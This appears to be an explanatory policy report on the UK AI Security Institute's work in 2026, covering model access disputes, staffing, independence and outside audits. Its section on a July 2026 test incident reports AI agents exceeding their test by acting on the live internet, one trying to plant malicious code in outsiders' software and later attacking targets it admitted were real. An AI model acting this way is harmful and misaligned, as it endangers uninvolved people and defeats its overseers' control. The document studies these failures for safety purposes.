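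There is better evidence that the tests changed models' safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says the institute helps companies find and fix weaknesses before a system is widely used. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers have an interest in praising their own institute, but companies have also given examples. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that one of the institute's jailbreaks had led it to restructure its safeguards.

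No company appears to have publicly cancelled or postponed a release because of AISI's results, and AISI has not asked for the power to make companies do so. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute to shared standards.

Government testing has had a more mixed effect on policy. In the clearest shift of 2026, the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The warning came from the company, though the institute's tests of the model in April gave it some independent support.

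On 29 November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and the next day he read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee. One passage warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

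People in government clearly read the institute's work, but the letter may not have changed Burnham's mind. He had already promised, in a UN speech in September, to work towards standards for the most capable systems. Byrne, the MP who questioned him, points out that Byrne's own committee had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. The letter probably made an existing policy more urgent and gave Burnham an authority to quote who did not work for an AI company.

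### Seventeen days without access

The institute relies on companies' permission to test unreleased models, and it would need new legislation to compel them to grant access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

In September 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Mythos 5.1, to some American organisations but not to the institute. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. According to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

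The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This reason makes some sense for models that are good at hacking, since a model might leak from any organisation with early access. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, Stan reports.

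In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described how the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the government had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The safety testing statement agreed at Bletchley gave each government a role in evaluating models developed in its own country, which fits the White House's position fairly well.

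The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since reversed the request (summarised by Reuters in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was somewhat longer for Anthropic's models because the company had already held back Mythos 5.1.

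The interruption was short, and Washington had asked to test first, not to exclude Britain permanently. The institute can also test models after release, or work on open-weight models and on research that needs no early access, such as its experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*. But new models come out so often that even 17 days can cover several releases, and a safeguard tested only after release can't be fixed before the public has a chance to get around it.

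Most discussion of the institute's access had been about whether companies would keep cooperating, but in September the obstacle was an allied government. Parliament could legally require OpenAI to submit any model it sells in Britain, but it could do much less about a model that the US government had told the company to keep in the United States. The European Commission's legal powers have the same weakness, since they depend on the company wanting to sell in Europe.

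### Hiring and keeping the testers

The AI Security Institute grew from about 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff two years later. Growing this fast required changes to the usual hiring rules. Besides its £66 million a year in funding, the institute lists over £15 million that it can give to outside researchers.

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which the Civil Service Commission enforces. In 2024 the institute told the commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The two bodies then tried "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to certain types of role without seeking approval for each appointment, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting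 urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report on how it used the approvals. The commission later let it make more of these appointments and extended the method to other organisations.

The disadvantage is that many of these jobs are temporary. The institute's head of testing started in 2025 on a 24-month appointment, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). Two years may suit a researcher who wants to work in government briefly and would never accept a permanent post, but it suits the institute less well because it needs staff who remember why its tests were designed as they were.

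Pay for top government posts has risen. AISI advertised for a Chief Research Officer at £230,000 to £240,000 a year, well above the prime minister's salary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still describe AISI's pay as lower than the private sector's, but say the institute has attracted top people. Given what companies were already offering in 2023, higher government salaries narrow the gap with private-sector pay but do not close it.

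Senior staff have changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June 2026. By September the director was Henry de Zoete, who signed the November letter with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new body unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government announced her move the day before Politico published its story about the White House.

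The institute kept working after these departures, and Leung kept a role there, so they do not amount to an exodus. But it has only 100 people to cover hacking, biology, persuasion, safeguards and loss of control, and a few departures could leave one of these subjects without anyone senior.

### Independence from the companies

The AI Security Institute needs the companies' goodwill, so it has a reason not to upset them. It describes its relations with them as close. Early access lets it see how they develop their models and, in its words, "support their safety-related decisions". It has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Several of its leaders came from AI companies, and staff on two-year appointments will soon be looking for new jobs, quite possibly at one of these companies.

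However, the institute has published results unwelcome to AI companies. It reported that it could break every model's safeguards, and in August 2026 it named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in an account of agents attacking people. A month later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The White House's request explains this much better than a wish to punish the institute does, particularly as OpenAI received the request too.

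The anonymous and combined results are more worrying. They protect commercial secrets, and companies might share less without them, but they also spare individual companies embarrassment. An outsider cannot tell whether the institute softened or omitted a finding to stay on good terms with a company. However, the Treasury funds the institute, so a company annoyed by a report can withdraw access but cannot cut the institute's budget.

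### An accident during a test

On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents in a hacking test had begun to act against real people and organisations outside the test. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published an account on 4 August.

The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by an outsider. The institute does not think anyone was harmed.

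The institute had given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, so they did not break out of a closed system. It had also switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it did not monitor the test as it ran. The challenge was close to impossible, which may have led the agents to try stranger methods. Testing a model without safeguards reveals more of its skill, but the model can also do more damage if the test goes wrong.

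The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls these changes a first phase and says the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October. The pause overlapped with the dispute over access, so for some days in late September the government could neither count on getting the newest American models nor run its most dangerous tests on the models it already had.

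The incident is a fair reason for governments to be cautious about running such tests, but not to leave them to companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed similar accidents. The institute also published its findings within a week. A smaller testing team might have missed the transfers, so governments that copy the British model have reason to spend money on security before they start testing hacking agents.

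The accident also led to some of the institute's more original research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it stated that an attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

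If a model behaves badly in a test and its reasoning mentions that the situation is probably fake, a tester may be inclined to discount the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence anyway, because the model may also mistake a real situation for a fake one. AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic analysed the incident separately, but the government's researchers were better placed to check whether other companies' models did the same.

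### Outside auditors instead

The United States is moving towards a different arrangement, in which companies hire outsiders to check them. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start before the standards they should check against are settled.

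An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). By contrast, companies can refuse to be examined by the British institute.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* shows what a good outside review can do. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect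 a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The UK institute has published little criticism this blunt of a named company. Its reports mostly describe what a model did in a test, while METR judged whether a company's whole argument for safety was sound. This suggests that a nonprofit can be at least as independent as a government body and more critical in public. But METR also relied on Anthropic to show it the unpublished material, so its access was no more secure than the institute's.

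Commercial auditors would have a conflict of interest that neither METR's review nor the institute's budget removes. A company that hires its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year, which is the danger Clark and Hadfield saw in regulatory markets. An auditor with six companies as customers could hardly afford to lose one, so government still needs staff who can repeat part of an audit.

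Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's institute help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, that the national accreditation service certify private firms that meet them, and that the government buy from those firms. Inspect, the free testing software that the institute built, could become the standard tool. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri present the plan partly as a way for the institute to depend less on early access to models. It might do so for a while, but the institute's own hacking tests went out of date in about two years, and if its staff stopped seeing the newest models, the requirements they wrote would soon be out of date too.
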